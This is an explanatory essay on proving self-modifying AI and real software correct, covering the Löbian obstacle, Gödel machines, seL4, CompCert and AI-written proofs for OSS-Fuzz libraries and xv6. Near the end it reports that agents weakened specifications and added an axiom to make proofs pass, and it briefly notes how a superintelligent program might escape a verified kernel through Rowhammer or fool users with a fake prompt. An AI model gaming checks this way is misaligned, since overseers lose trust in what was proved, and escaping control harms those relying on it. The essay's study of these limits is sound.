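A2 reads A1's code and proves that A1 will depart from its default only after finding a proof in T1 that its action is good. The extra axioms in T2 imply that any action proved good in T1 really is good, so A2 builds A1. A1 may later build A0, and A2's proof covers that decision even though A2 has never read A0's code. A1 approves A0 in the same way, using its axioms about T0. A0 can still prove that ordinary actions are good, but it has no axiom about the truth of what ZFC proves, so the chain stops there.

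Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent starting with T7 could rewrite itself only seven times, which they don't find particularly satisfactory. But they note that a single standard assumption about very large infinite sets implies that every theory in the sequence is consistent, so designers could just as well start with T1,000,000,000. The limit applies only to the number of generations, since an agent can build any number of successors that all use the next theory down. Running out of generations therefore looks manageable. A more lasting problem is that no successor can adopt axioms stronger than its parent's, even if it finds good reasons to believe them.

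### Other ways round the obstacle

Fallenstein also constructed an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements, in which each theory proves that the next can be trusted, so there is no last generation. The trust is limited to statements of the form "for every number ℓ, ψ(k, ℓ)", where an algorithm can check each case. Many safety rules have this form, such as "for every ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world before time ℓ", if a computer could simulate the environment. The trust does not cover "the button will be pressed eventually", which claims that some suitable time exists, so the procrastination argument fails. With Soares, Fallenstein sketched how to use the sequence for expected utility when later rewards count for less, but they still considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

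Another approach restricts what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act on them, or limiting which parts of its code a self-modifying machine may rewrite. A successor that only proves theorems would be an assistant, like the AI systems people already use to write proofs in Lean. The drawback is that something else has to act on the theorems.

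Critch (2016) proves in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that a version of Löb's theorem applies even to real agents, which can only find proofs up to a certain length. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k characters, let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If T proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, then T also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. A general guarantee about proofs within a growing length limit therefore leads to the same problem as one about proofs of any length.

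For one fixed length limit, T can prove the guarantee by checking whether each text up to that length is a proof. But with an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10^2000 texts of 1,000 characters. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves a weaker form of one of Critch's assumptions, about how efficiently a theory can check its own proofs, and shows that this weaker form is enough for the bounded theorem.

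The bounded theorem can also be used to show that certain programs will cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. Critch considers a program called FairBot that reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof, within k characters, that the opponent will cooperate with it. For large enough k, two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to need the other to cooperate first. Critch writes that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists tried to predict this outcome without hints in front of him, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he did. The programs' code guarantees that they will cooperate if there is a short enough proof that they do, and by the bounded theorem such a proof exists. So programs can sometimes prove what similar programs will do,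 if their designers have written the code so that the existence of a short enough proof that the programs will act in a certain way ensures that they do.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) blocks Löb's theorem by dropping fact (c), so that an agent may know something without knowing that it knows it. The proof above then fails at step 3. This may describe human knowledge realistically, but it doesn't help an agent that relies on proofs in a theory like ZFC, because (c) is a mathematical fact about such a theory and a designer can't drop it.

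*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents tile, but the paper sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility. Probabilities don't remove every problem with self-reference, though. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which used probabilities to try to avoid the obstacle, suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

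Probabilistic trust is also weaker than a proof of correctness. If each rewrite had an independent 0.1% chance of introducing a serious error, the chance of at least one such error in 1,000 rewrites would be about 63%. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proves that, under a wide range of conditions, a statistical classifier that screens proposed modifications will eventually accept almost no improvements if its error rate falls fast enough to keep the total risk finite. Verifying each modification instead of classifying it statistically avoids this limit. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in the successor over a limited period.

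### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a self-improving program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is useful. *Gödel Machines* describes it as starting with a problem-solving method and a proof searcher. The searcher has axioms that describe the hardware, the program's entire initial code and a utility function, which assigns a value to outcomes. *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007) adds axioms about whatever the designers know of the environment. The searcher systematically tries programs that generate proofs. When one of them proves that a rewrite would increase utility, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the searcher.

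Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is globally optimal. This is because the machine rewrites itself only after proving that doing so now is better than continuing to search, even counting the chance of finding a better rewrite later. "Optimal" here is relative to the axioms and the utility function, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a useful rewrite.

In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), Schmidhuber argues that if no rewrite is provably useful, humans will not find one either. This is true only if they restrict themselves to the machine's axioms. People can adopt a new axiom, as they can for the 215-state machine that ZFC cannot settle, or try a rewrite and judge it by the results.

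The machine's proofs also depend on its description of the hardware. If the axioms treated integers as unbounded, as Bentley's proof of binary search did, the machine could prove that a rewrite was useful and then crash when it ran the new code. The machine's knowledge of its environment is even less certain. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that an agent must assume some initial probabilities for its observations and for the reliability of its memory. These assumptions are arbitrary, so formal proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations based on the same assumptions.

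Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the Löbian obstacle too. A Gödel machine cannot prove the consistency of a successor that checks proofs in the same theory. It also has trouble assessing what would happen if it left its code alone, because it can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If the theory is inconsistent, the machine's future self could prove anything, and might by luck choose and carry out the best possible plan. The machine therefore can't prove that a rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

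This argument rules out only one natural way of justifying a rewrite, and others may still work. For example, if a rewrite only replaces a sorting routine with a faster one that gives identical results, the machine might be able to compare the two versions step by step without settling whether its theory is consistent.

### Where the obstacle does not apply

An agent meets the Löbian obstacle when it has to approve proofs that its successor will find later. It doesn't meet it when it proves that particular code satisfies a fixed specification. Suppose an AI controls a drug pump, and the specification is that the dose must always be between 0 and 10 units:

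```
dose(patient):
    x := planner(patient)
    return max(0, min(x, 10))
```

The last line alone guarantees the limit, as long as the planner has no other way to affect the pump. The planner may be far more intelligent than the program that wrote it, and may itself work by searching for proofs. The proof doesn't depend on how the planner works, and it never uses the step from □φ to φ. Each version can therefore prove the same thing about the next one in the same theory, for any number of generations.

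The obstacle returns if the successor is allowed to replace the last line whenever it finds a proof in T that the new line also respects the limit. To approve that policy in advance, the parent would have to prove that everything T proves about future lines is true.

People outside the system can approve this policy more easily, because they can assume that T is consistent. Suppose T proved that a new line stays within the limit, but the line gave one patient 11 units. T could also prove that the line gives 11 units, by working through the calculation, so T would be inconsistent. If T is consistent, every line adopted under this policy therefore stays within the limit, however many generations there are. For specifications that an algorithm cannot check case by case, people would need the stronger assumption that T's theorems of that kind are true.

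This argument requires that the proof checker never become more permissive. The program could still switch to a faster checker if it first proved that the new one accepts only proofs that the old one would accept. Proving this about two specific pieces of code doesn't require proving that either checker is sound. The obstacle would matter again if the program were to adopt stronger axioms or abandon formal proof, but people could reserve those decisions for themselves. That would limit how the program could improve itself, but it wouldn't require a descending series of theories.

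Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, has built a small working system along these lines. Its main part is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and those programs can change the interpreter's rules. Every change must come with a proof that it is a conservative extension, which roughly means that whatever worked before still works the same way, and Lean's kernel must accept the proof. People, language models or search procedures can propose changes. In one example, the system accepts a new rule under which applying a number to other numbers multiplies them, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a rule that would double every numerical result, because no valid proof for it exists.

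Amin's system also has several levels, and the policy for accepting changes at one level can itself be changed with the approval of the level above. The example shows that a program can keep modifying itself, proving that each change meets a specification, without ever proving that its own reasoning is sound. However, an interpreter is far simpler than a superintelligent program, and "nothing that worked before has changed" is a much simpler specification than anything people would want from one. Amin lists as open questions what happens when such approvals are repeated many times, and which systems cannot be combined with which kinds of gate.

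Few people have worked on the harder case of successors that choose by proof. The posts listed on LessWrong's *tiling agents* page include one from 2015 marked as a very early draft, a "preliminary attempt" from 2018, and two from 2024 in which a researcher seeks funding and collaborators. A document Open Philanthropy published in 2016 says that a project to build this kind of reasoning into the proof assistant HOL was progressing slowly because parts of HOL itself were unpolished. More recent theoretical work has often studied general limits instead. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), for example, proves that no procedure can certify every possible improvement, a result closely related to Rice's theorem.

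## Programs verified by people, and the faults found later

None of these theorems prevents people from proving a particular program correct, and since the 2000s a few teams have done so for software far larger than binary search. The best-known examples are seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler. Both have had users and determined testers for years, which provides some evidence about what can still go wrong with a verified program.

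### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant) is the part that runs with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can disrupt every other program on the machine. A microkernel is a kernel kept as small as possible by moving services such as file storage and device drivers into ordinary programs. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a microkernel with about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and a proof in Isabelle that the C code meets its specification.

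The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel:

1. The abstract specification defines the effect of every request that a program can make to the kernel, but not how the kernel carries it out.
2. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. A tool translated it into Isabelle from a prototype in the programming language Haskell.
3. The C code is what actually runs. Isabelle reads it through a formal model of the C language.

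A detailed description refines a simpler one if the simpler one allows every behavior that the detailed one allows. The team proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code refines the abstract specification.

Each of these proofs uses a relation that matches detailed states to simpler ones. Suppose the simpler description treats the tasks waiting to run as a list, while the C code stores them as records in memory that point to one another. The two states match if following the pointers gives the same tasks in the same order. The team had to show that whenever the C code takes a step from a matching state, the simpler description allows a step after which the two states match again. By induction, they then stay matched however many requests programs make.

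Most of the work went into invariants, which are like the loop invariant for binary search but hold for the whole kernel. The team proved more than 150. One is that if an object in the kernel's memory refers to a second object, the kernel can trace the reference back from the second to the first. The kernel uses this when it deletes an object, to clear every remaining reference to that object.

If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never loops forever, and handles every malformed request as specified. The team assumed that programs running on the kernel could make arbitrary changes to any memory they can access, so the theorem holds even if those programs are buggy or malicious. It would also hold for a superintelligent program, and nobody would need to understand how that program worked. But the theorem covers only the kernel, and doesn't show that a program will make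 good use of the access people give it.

The proof was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. About 9 went into reusable tools and libraries, and 11 into proof work specific to seL4. Designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. While proving the C code correct, the team found 144 defects in it, many of them simple typing mistakes. In one, the code compared a value with zero to check whether any interrupt was active, although the hardware uses 255 to mean "none". Student projects and work on a version for other processors had already revealed 16 defects. The proof found many defects that ordinary use had missed, but the counts aren't a fair comparison of proof with testing, since nobody had set out to test the code exhaustively.

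### What seL4's proofs leave out

According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, 7,500 lines of the original kernel's C code were verified. The other 1,200 lines, which start the machine, were not. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the correctness of this boot code as an assumption, along with that of the assembly code, the hardware, and the handling of caches (small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data). The proofs also assume that devices able to write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel.

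The first proof also assumed that the compiler was correct. For some processors, an automatic tool now proves that the compiled binary matches the C code, so people no longer have to trust the compiler there. Other proofs show that the kernel can stop programs from altering or learning each other's data without authorization. The proof about learning data covers only the channels in the hardware model, which omits timing, so a program might still leak a secret through how long its operations take. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes continuing work on a proof that rules out such leaks.

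Software can also make a hardware assumption false. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses the same memory locations so often that bits in neighbouring ones change. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, says that if hardware misbehaves like this, "all bets are off". A superintelligent program trying to escape from a verified kernel would have good reason to look for such attacks, because the theorem does not cover them.

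In March 2026 Heiser, one of seL4's creators, wrote that the verification rules out kernel crashes. In July the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced a fix for a critical crash in every earlier version for certain 32-bit ARM processors, including verified configurations. A program with enough authority could map some memory, remove the table the processor used to locate it, and then have the kernel perform cache maintenance on it. The kernel didn't check whether the memory was still mapped, so the operation failed and crashed the system.

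The theorem was still true, because it assumed that cache operations have no effect on how the kernel behaves. That assumption holds only if the kernel uses them correctly. The fault was in a part of the system that Klein and colleagues had said in 2009 was unproved. They relied on ordinary testing for cache operations, and said that a more detailed hardware model could bring them into the proof. Systems built with seL4's two main frameworks don't give their components the access needed to trigger the fault.

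People have found more faults in unverified configurations of seL4. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed a crash that had affected certain unverified configurations for Intel-type processors since version 4.0.0. According to the Foundation's *seL4 News*, work on version 17.0.0 concentrated on unverified configurations and on code in verified configurations that the proofs don't cover. The AI company Anthropic reported some of the faults fixed in that version.

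### CompCert

A correct program can still fail if the compiler translates it wrongly. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from a version of GCC, a widely used C compiler, that shipped with the Ubuntu operating system. The program tested whether 1 was greater than 255, and the compiled version returned true.

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and his colleagues wrote and verified mainly in Coq. Its central theorem is that compilation preserves the program's meaning, so every observable behaviour of the compiled program is one that the source program allows. Observable behaviour means the inputs and outputs in order, and whether the program stops or runs forever. The theorem covers source programs that CompCert compiles without reporting an error and that never do anything the C standard leaves undefined, such as reading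 past the end of an array.

Anything proved about the observable behaviour of S therefore also holds for T. But the translation doesn't correct mistakes in S, so if S is a binary search that returns the wrong position, T will too. The theorem also allows CompCert to reject a program, and it sets no limit on running time or memory, so T may run out of memory where S on paper would not.

In 2011 the proof didn't cover the front end, which translates the source text into the first of the compiler's internal languages, or the assembler, which turns the compiler's output into machine code. The theorem also depended on formal definitions of C and of each processor's instructions, which people had written.

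### Testing compilers with random programs

Yang and colleagues spent three years testing C compilers with Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined and allows compilers a choice in 52 more. Csmith generates only programs whose results don't depend on any of these, so each has only one correct result on a given type of machine. Each program ends by printing a number computed from its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the numbers. If one compiler's number differed from the majority's, that compiler was probably wrong.

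"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes tests that found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used compiler. The bugs were reported to 11 development teams. Every compiler tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert had few bugs, though, and they were in different places from those in the other compilers.

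Six of the bugs made CompCert generate wrong code, and all six were in its unverified front end. For example, the front end mistranslated a test of whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. The test should always be true, but the compiled program evaluated it as false.

Two more faults came from an incomplete model of PowerPC processors. CompCert generated an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit field for that number can't hold anything below −32,768. The model omitted this limit, much as Bentley's proof of binary search omitted the one on integers. CompCert's developers had expected the assembler to reject such numbers, and it did. Csmith also found a handful of crashes in CompCert.

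A compiler's middle end rewrites programs to make them faster. The researchers found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, which is verified, but they found some in the middle end of every other compiler they tested. Of the 79 bugs they found in GCC, 49 were in the middle end. After CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end, the researchers tested a development version for about six years of processor time and found no case where it produced wrong code.

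This is good evidence that the proof worked, though CompCert attempts fewer optimizations than GCC or LLVM and so has fewer opportunities to go wrong. Csmith's programs also left out floating-point numbers, strings, recursion and several other common features of C, so the six years of testing provide little evidence about how CompCert handles them.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even when some of them crash or messages go missing. The rules that keep them consistent, called protocols, are notoriously hard to program correctly. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications, writing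 test cases, and running the systems while duplicating messages and causing disk errors.

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old saved state before writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool accepted any program if the prover crashed |
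| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's did not require the system to carry out each request only once |
| The protocols | 0 | |

The 11 bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about the rest of the machine. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed a reliable network, but the program sent its messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. Because of duplicates, a user could see a reply to a message but not the message itself.

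One of the 11 faults crashed the server inside a function that Coq had generated from verified code. The function called itself once for every missing log entry, so it ran out of the memory set aside for such calls when a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not account for that memory.

The worst tool bug could appear whenever the prover crashed. The researchers noticed it because IronFleet's package came with incompatible libraries that crashed the prover, but running out of memory could have had the same effect. The build tool read only the first message in the output and missed the one about the crash, so it reported the program as verified and built it, even if the program contained a plainly false statement. The bug was not in the parts of the tools that reason about proofs, and Fonseca and colleagues fixed it by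 changing the order in which the build tool looked for the two messages.

Neither specification bug caused a failure in the programs as written. To show that IronFleet's bug mattered, the researchers changed seven lines of code to switch off the check for repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers knew about the gap but didn't consider it a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they had proved. In Chapar, a test program checked a condition that was always true at that point, so verifying it established nothing.

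The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol bugs. A sample of one year's bug reports from four widely used unverified systems contained 555 bugs, of which only 12, about 2%, were protocol bugs. About 70% of the 555 were in data storage and management tools, which the three verified prototypes mostly lacked. Verifying the hardest part of a system can therefore leave most of its bugs in place.

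### How far the pattern carries

In all these cases, the known faults are mostly outside the proved part. This is partly inevitable, because no fault can contradict a sound theorem. The more informative finding is that the formal models of C, processors and networks were accurate enough for the theorems to hold in practice. Thousands of lines of verified code ran for years with hardly any visible errors, and people could trace most of those errors to a specific assumption.

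None of the studies searched everywhere for faults. Fonseca and colleagues didn't look for them in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifiers, so they were unlikely to find a soundness bug. They also warn against generalizing from three systems and 16 bugs.

The verified programs were unusual as well. Experts wrote them, often together with the people doing the proofs, and left out whatever would have made the proofs too hard. The seL4 team banned several features of C, kept interrupts mostly off while the kernel was running, and used only one processor core. They also let programs outside the kernel decide how to allocate memory. This made the kernel easier to verify, but Klein and colleagues acknowledge that whichever program makes those decisions must still be trusted. The designers of a superintelligent program could make similar choices if they planned for verification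 from the start. If they began with a finished program not written with proofs in mind, they would have much less evidence that it could be verified.

### Why human effort did not scale

Heiser writes that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. This is partly because every operation must preserve every invariant, so a kernel with twice as many operations and invariants needs about four times as many checks.

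Verifying seL4's 8,700 lines took 11 person-years. A system of 20 million lines, about 2,300 times the size, would take roughly 25,000 person-years if effort grew in proportion to size, or about 58 million if the specification grew along with the code and effort grew with the square of the specification's size. Dividing the system into 2,300 independent modules would bring the total back down to 25,000. But Heiser calls this sort of estimate highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the original one, and the functions of a microkernel like seL4 are too interdependent to divide up much.

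Small programs cost less to verify. Klein and colleagues expected that the proof for a second kernel of the same kind would take only 6 person-years. Including design and coding, they expected the kernel to cost about twice as much as ordinary development. Heiser says that the original proof cost no more than traditional methods for highly reliable software, which give no guarantees. He still thinks that so much work is justified only for a program that many people will reuse.

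The work also doesn't end with the first proof. Klein and colleagues recorded what several changes cost them:

- Small optimizations were cheap to re-verify, roughly in proportion to their size.
- A new request that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a person-week to prove.
- Adding interrupts and a fuller system of memory management took several person-months to build and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.
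- A feature that let one program reply to another more efficiently changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, or 17% of the original effort.

The last change took a lot of work because it broke invariants that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. Klein and colleagues could point to one way that verification reduced work, since nobody would have to fix implementation bugs in the verified code any more. The cache crash of 2026 was an exception to this.

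Since 2009 seL4 has grown to between 10,000 and 12,000 lines of code, and its proofs to well over a million lines. Its largest new feature lets the kernel limit how much processor time each task may use, so that less important tasks can't delay critical ones. Heiser expected the proof for the version with this feature to be finished in 2027. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the original verification, completed it for RISC-V processors in June 2026 and is still working on the proof for 64-bit ARM. In August it finished the proof that the standard kernel protects secrets on 64-bit ARM. The new proofs uncovered several of the faults that version 16.0.0 fixed.

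The seL4 Foundation counted 18 of the kernel's 32 configurations as verified when the first correctness proof for 64-bit ARM was still unfinished. Proofs for several processor cores are still in progress. The foundation's *Verified Configurations* page explains that verification still takes more time than writing the software. Even so, car makers and defence agencies use seL4. At a 2021 hacking conference, the US defence research agency DARPA invited people to take over a drone running seL4, and nobody succeeded.

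CompCert now has a verified parser, which works out the grammatical structure of the source text, and it supports 64-bit ARM and RISC-V processors. The company AbsInt sells it to makers of safety-critical software. Its main theorem still doesn't cover assembling the machine code or linking it with other code.

All these figures are for proofs that people wrote largely by hand. AI agents have since begun to take over that work, including for xv6, a small teaching kernel.

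## Proofs written by AI agents

Verifying seL4 took about half a person-day of work per line of code. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) uses this figure to explain why few companies verify their software. For most programs, the bugs cost less than the proofs would, especially since users suffer most of the harm. Kleppmann guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. By December 2025, however, language models could write them with an expert's guidance. He thought they might manage without the expert within a few years, and predicted that formal verification would then go mainstream.

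Kleppmann also thought language models were unusually well suited to writing proofs, because the proof checker catches their mistakes. As AI writes more of the world's code, he would rather have AI prove the code correct than ask people to review it. In 2026, several teams tried using AI to prove existing software correct.

### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's Claude wrote the proofs, in a collaboration with the startup Theorem. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software, so each already had at least one fuzz test. A typical test looks something like this:

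```
fuzz_test(data):
    tree := parse(data)
    free(tree)
    exit normally
```

The researchers turned each fuzz test into a theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the general form: for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them. Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points, about two per library, and Rocq's proof checker accepted them. The work took a few weeks.

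Using fuzz tests this way avoids much of the work of writing specifications, because the libraries' developers had already written down what must not happen. It also limits what the theorems prove. A no-crash theorem would rule out the faulty binary search that reads past the end of its list, but not the one that misses the only element of a one-element list. Some fuzz tests check for more than crashes. If a test compresses data, decompresses it and asserts that the result equals the original, the theorem covers that assertion too.

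The proofs apply to particular binaries, the files of machine instructions that a compiler produces. Each is a single-threaded program for a RISC-V processor, running on a model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory. Compiling the same library for a phone or a laptop produces a different binary, which the theorem doesn't cover. A library may also have functions that no fuzz test calls. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing specifications for some targets it could not prove.

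The proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's Russian news report on the study, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A binary of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines. The software researcher Keles puts the total at a billion lines in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026).

Claude found bugs while trying to write the proofs, and it wrote patches for them. OpenNET reports that there were hundreds, all of which fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Anthropic reports that some of the bugs had gone unnoticed for years. This is good evidence that proofs find errors that fuzzing doesn't, even in heavily fuzzed code. It also weakens the main practical argument for preferring fuzzing, that proofs don't scale to real software.

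The same project included two attempts to prove more than the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matches a formal description of how Python programs behave. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and CPython, the standard implementation. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases and that the rest, roughly 850 programs, were known edge cases. The proof could not have revealed these differences because it showed only that the interpreter matches the formal description.

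RISC-V is relatively easy to model, but most laptops and servers use x86 processors, which have a much messier instruction set. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), published on 30 October, presents a proof about an entire x86 program running on Linux, including the standard C library code it uses. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 produced the proof using AI models and expert guidance. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. The restriction to RISC-V therefore looks temporary, although one program is much less than 239 entry points.

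### The xv6 operating system

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, had AI agents prove much more than the absence of crashes in xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, fewer than seL4 had in 2009, but it does several things that the seL4 team avoided to keep their proof manageable. It contains a file system, runs on several processor cores at once, and allows interrupts while kernel code is running.

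xv6 was not designed to be verified. Kaashoek and Zeldovich fixed the bugs they found and made a few other minor changes, such as disabling some unsafe debugging code, but otherwise verified it as it was. Together with the OSS-Fuzz libraries, this is the best evidence so far that a program doesn't have to be specially built for verification.

Their kernel theorem concerns the exact bytes that the compiler produced and the initial contents of the disk. If the compiler had mistranslated the code in a way that broke the theorem, the proof would have failed, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The theorem implies that:

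- the kernel always maintains its own invariants;
- programs running on it cannot corrupt its memory;
- the file system stays consistent even if the power fails at any moment;
- the kernel never makes the hardware do anything undefined.

They used this to derive a second theorem about what a user can see on the console. It covers the kernel and several ordinary programs, including the shell, which reads and carries out the user's commands.

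| What the user does | What the system may print |
|---|---|
| Types "echo hello world" | "hello world", or one of a few listed errors, such as a failure to start the echo program |
| Saves the word "again" in a file, switches the machine off and on, and searches the file | "again", or a listed error |
| Runs an unverified program in a sandbox | Anything until the next restart, then only what the rules allow |
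| Overwrites the shell with other text | Anything, even after a restart, although the kernel still protects itself |

The sandbox is the most relevant part for a superintelligent program. The theorem covers any program that runs in it, however clever. Such a program could change only files it already had open, and it could not damage the kernel. But the theorem does not limit what the program could print or what it could persuade someone to do. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that it could display a fake shell prompt, and the user might not notice.

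The theorem also leaves out liveness, the property that something will eventually happen. It defines which output is legal but doesn't guarantee any output, so a computer that printed nothing would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it does print. They did not prove that every program keeps making progress, or that one program cannot learn another's secrets. Researchers have proved results about secrecy for seL4, though not about leaks through timing.

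The trusted base consists of Rocq's proof checker and a model of the computer. For the processor, Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official RISC-V model, written in the Sail language. They wrote the models of the memory, disk and other devices themselves. The memory model assumes that each core's writes reach shared memory in the order the core made them, although other cores may read them out of order. The theorem wouldn't apply to a processor whose writes could arrive in a different order.

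To test the model, they ran short programs on an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulation of a third processor design. They then had to prove in Rocq that the model allows each result they observed. This is a sensible check, because a theorem about every behaviour in the model is useful only if the model includes everything the hardware can do. But it is still testing, so it could miss a rare behaviour.

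### Thirteen bugs

The project found 13 bugs: ten in the kernel, one in the search program grep, one in the Sail model, and one in the tool that translates that model into Lean.

Some were familiar mistakes. The kernel counts how many names each file has, but did not check whether the count had grown too large. With enough names, the count wrapped round to a negative number, much like the midpoint in binary search, and deleting one of the names then crashed the kernel. A command to kill process number 0, which doesn't exist, marked an empty slot in the process table as killed, and the next program to use the slot died as soon as it started. Grep silently stopped searching when it reached a line of 1,023 bytes or more.

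One bug depended on timing. While one process was deleting a file, for a moment the file's record on disk was marked as free but the kernel was still using its copy in memory. If a second process created and deleted a file at that moment, the record could be lost until the next restart. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a fix but worried that it might break something else in the file system. Once they had proved the kernel correct with the fix, they were confident enough to add it to the official version of xv6.

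The fault in the Sail model concerned page tables, which record what memory each program may use. One core could remove an entry while another was about to mark it as used. The second core would then write the whole entry back without checking that it was still valid, so a program could regain access to memory the kernel had taken away. Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed the problem because they couldn't finish a proof, and the model's developers agreed that the error was real.

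That error blocked the proof because it made the kernel look less safe than it would be on correct hardware. An error that made the kernel look safer would be more dangerous. If the model left out something that real processors do, the proofs would become easier, and writing them would not reveal the omission.

An agent found the translation bug while porting the proofs to Lean. In Sail, if A is false, then "A and B" is false and B never runs. The Lean version ran B anyway, so any changes B made to the machine's state took effect. Kaashoek and Zeldovich fixed the translation tool.

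### Where the agents needed direction

The xv6 proof took 102 days, including building the framework for it. Even if both researchers worked on it full time, that is well under one person-year, compared with about 20 person-years for seL4. The comparison is rough because the theorems differ and tools have improved a lot since 2009, but a gap that large is hard to explain without the agents.

The researchers guided the agents with prompts that were, in total, about three times as long as their paper, which is over 45 pages. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with the model Fable directing large tasks and the cheaper models Opus and Sonnet carrying out smaller ones. When a function had a clear specification, the agents were good at proving that the function met it, but they were bad at inventing abstractions, which are simpler concepts that let a proof ignore details.

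At first the agents described every file system operation in terms of individual blocks of data on the disk. The specifications became enormous, and small changes broke them. The researchers then made the agents define files, directories and the tree that connects them, and write the specifications in those terms. After that the agents could finish the proofs.

Several times an agent fell into what Kaashoek and Zeldovich call a spiral, adding lemmas for days without getting closer to the goal. When they asked for a proof that the kernel stays safe whatever a program does, one agent began writing theorems about every possible instruction and state of the program's memory. The usual remedy was to throw the work away and start again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project needed three attempts each. The researchers partly blame themselves, because in each case they hadn't fully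 understood the problem they were setting.

Agents also sometimes changed what they were supposed to prove. In one case, an agent could not prove a function correct because the code had a bug. The agent didn't notice the bug, and it modified the xv6 code and added an axiom to get past the difficulty. Early in the project, when specifications and proofs shared a file, agents sometimes weakened a specification to make it easier to prove. The researchers then moved specifications to separate files that the proving agents were not supposed to edit. They also had Rocq list every axiom the final theorem depended on.

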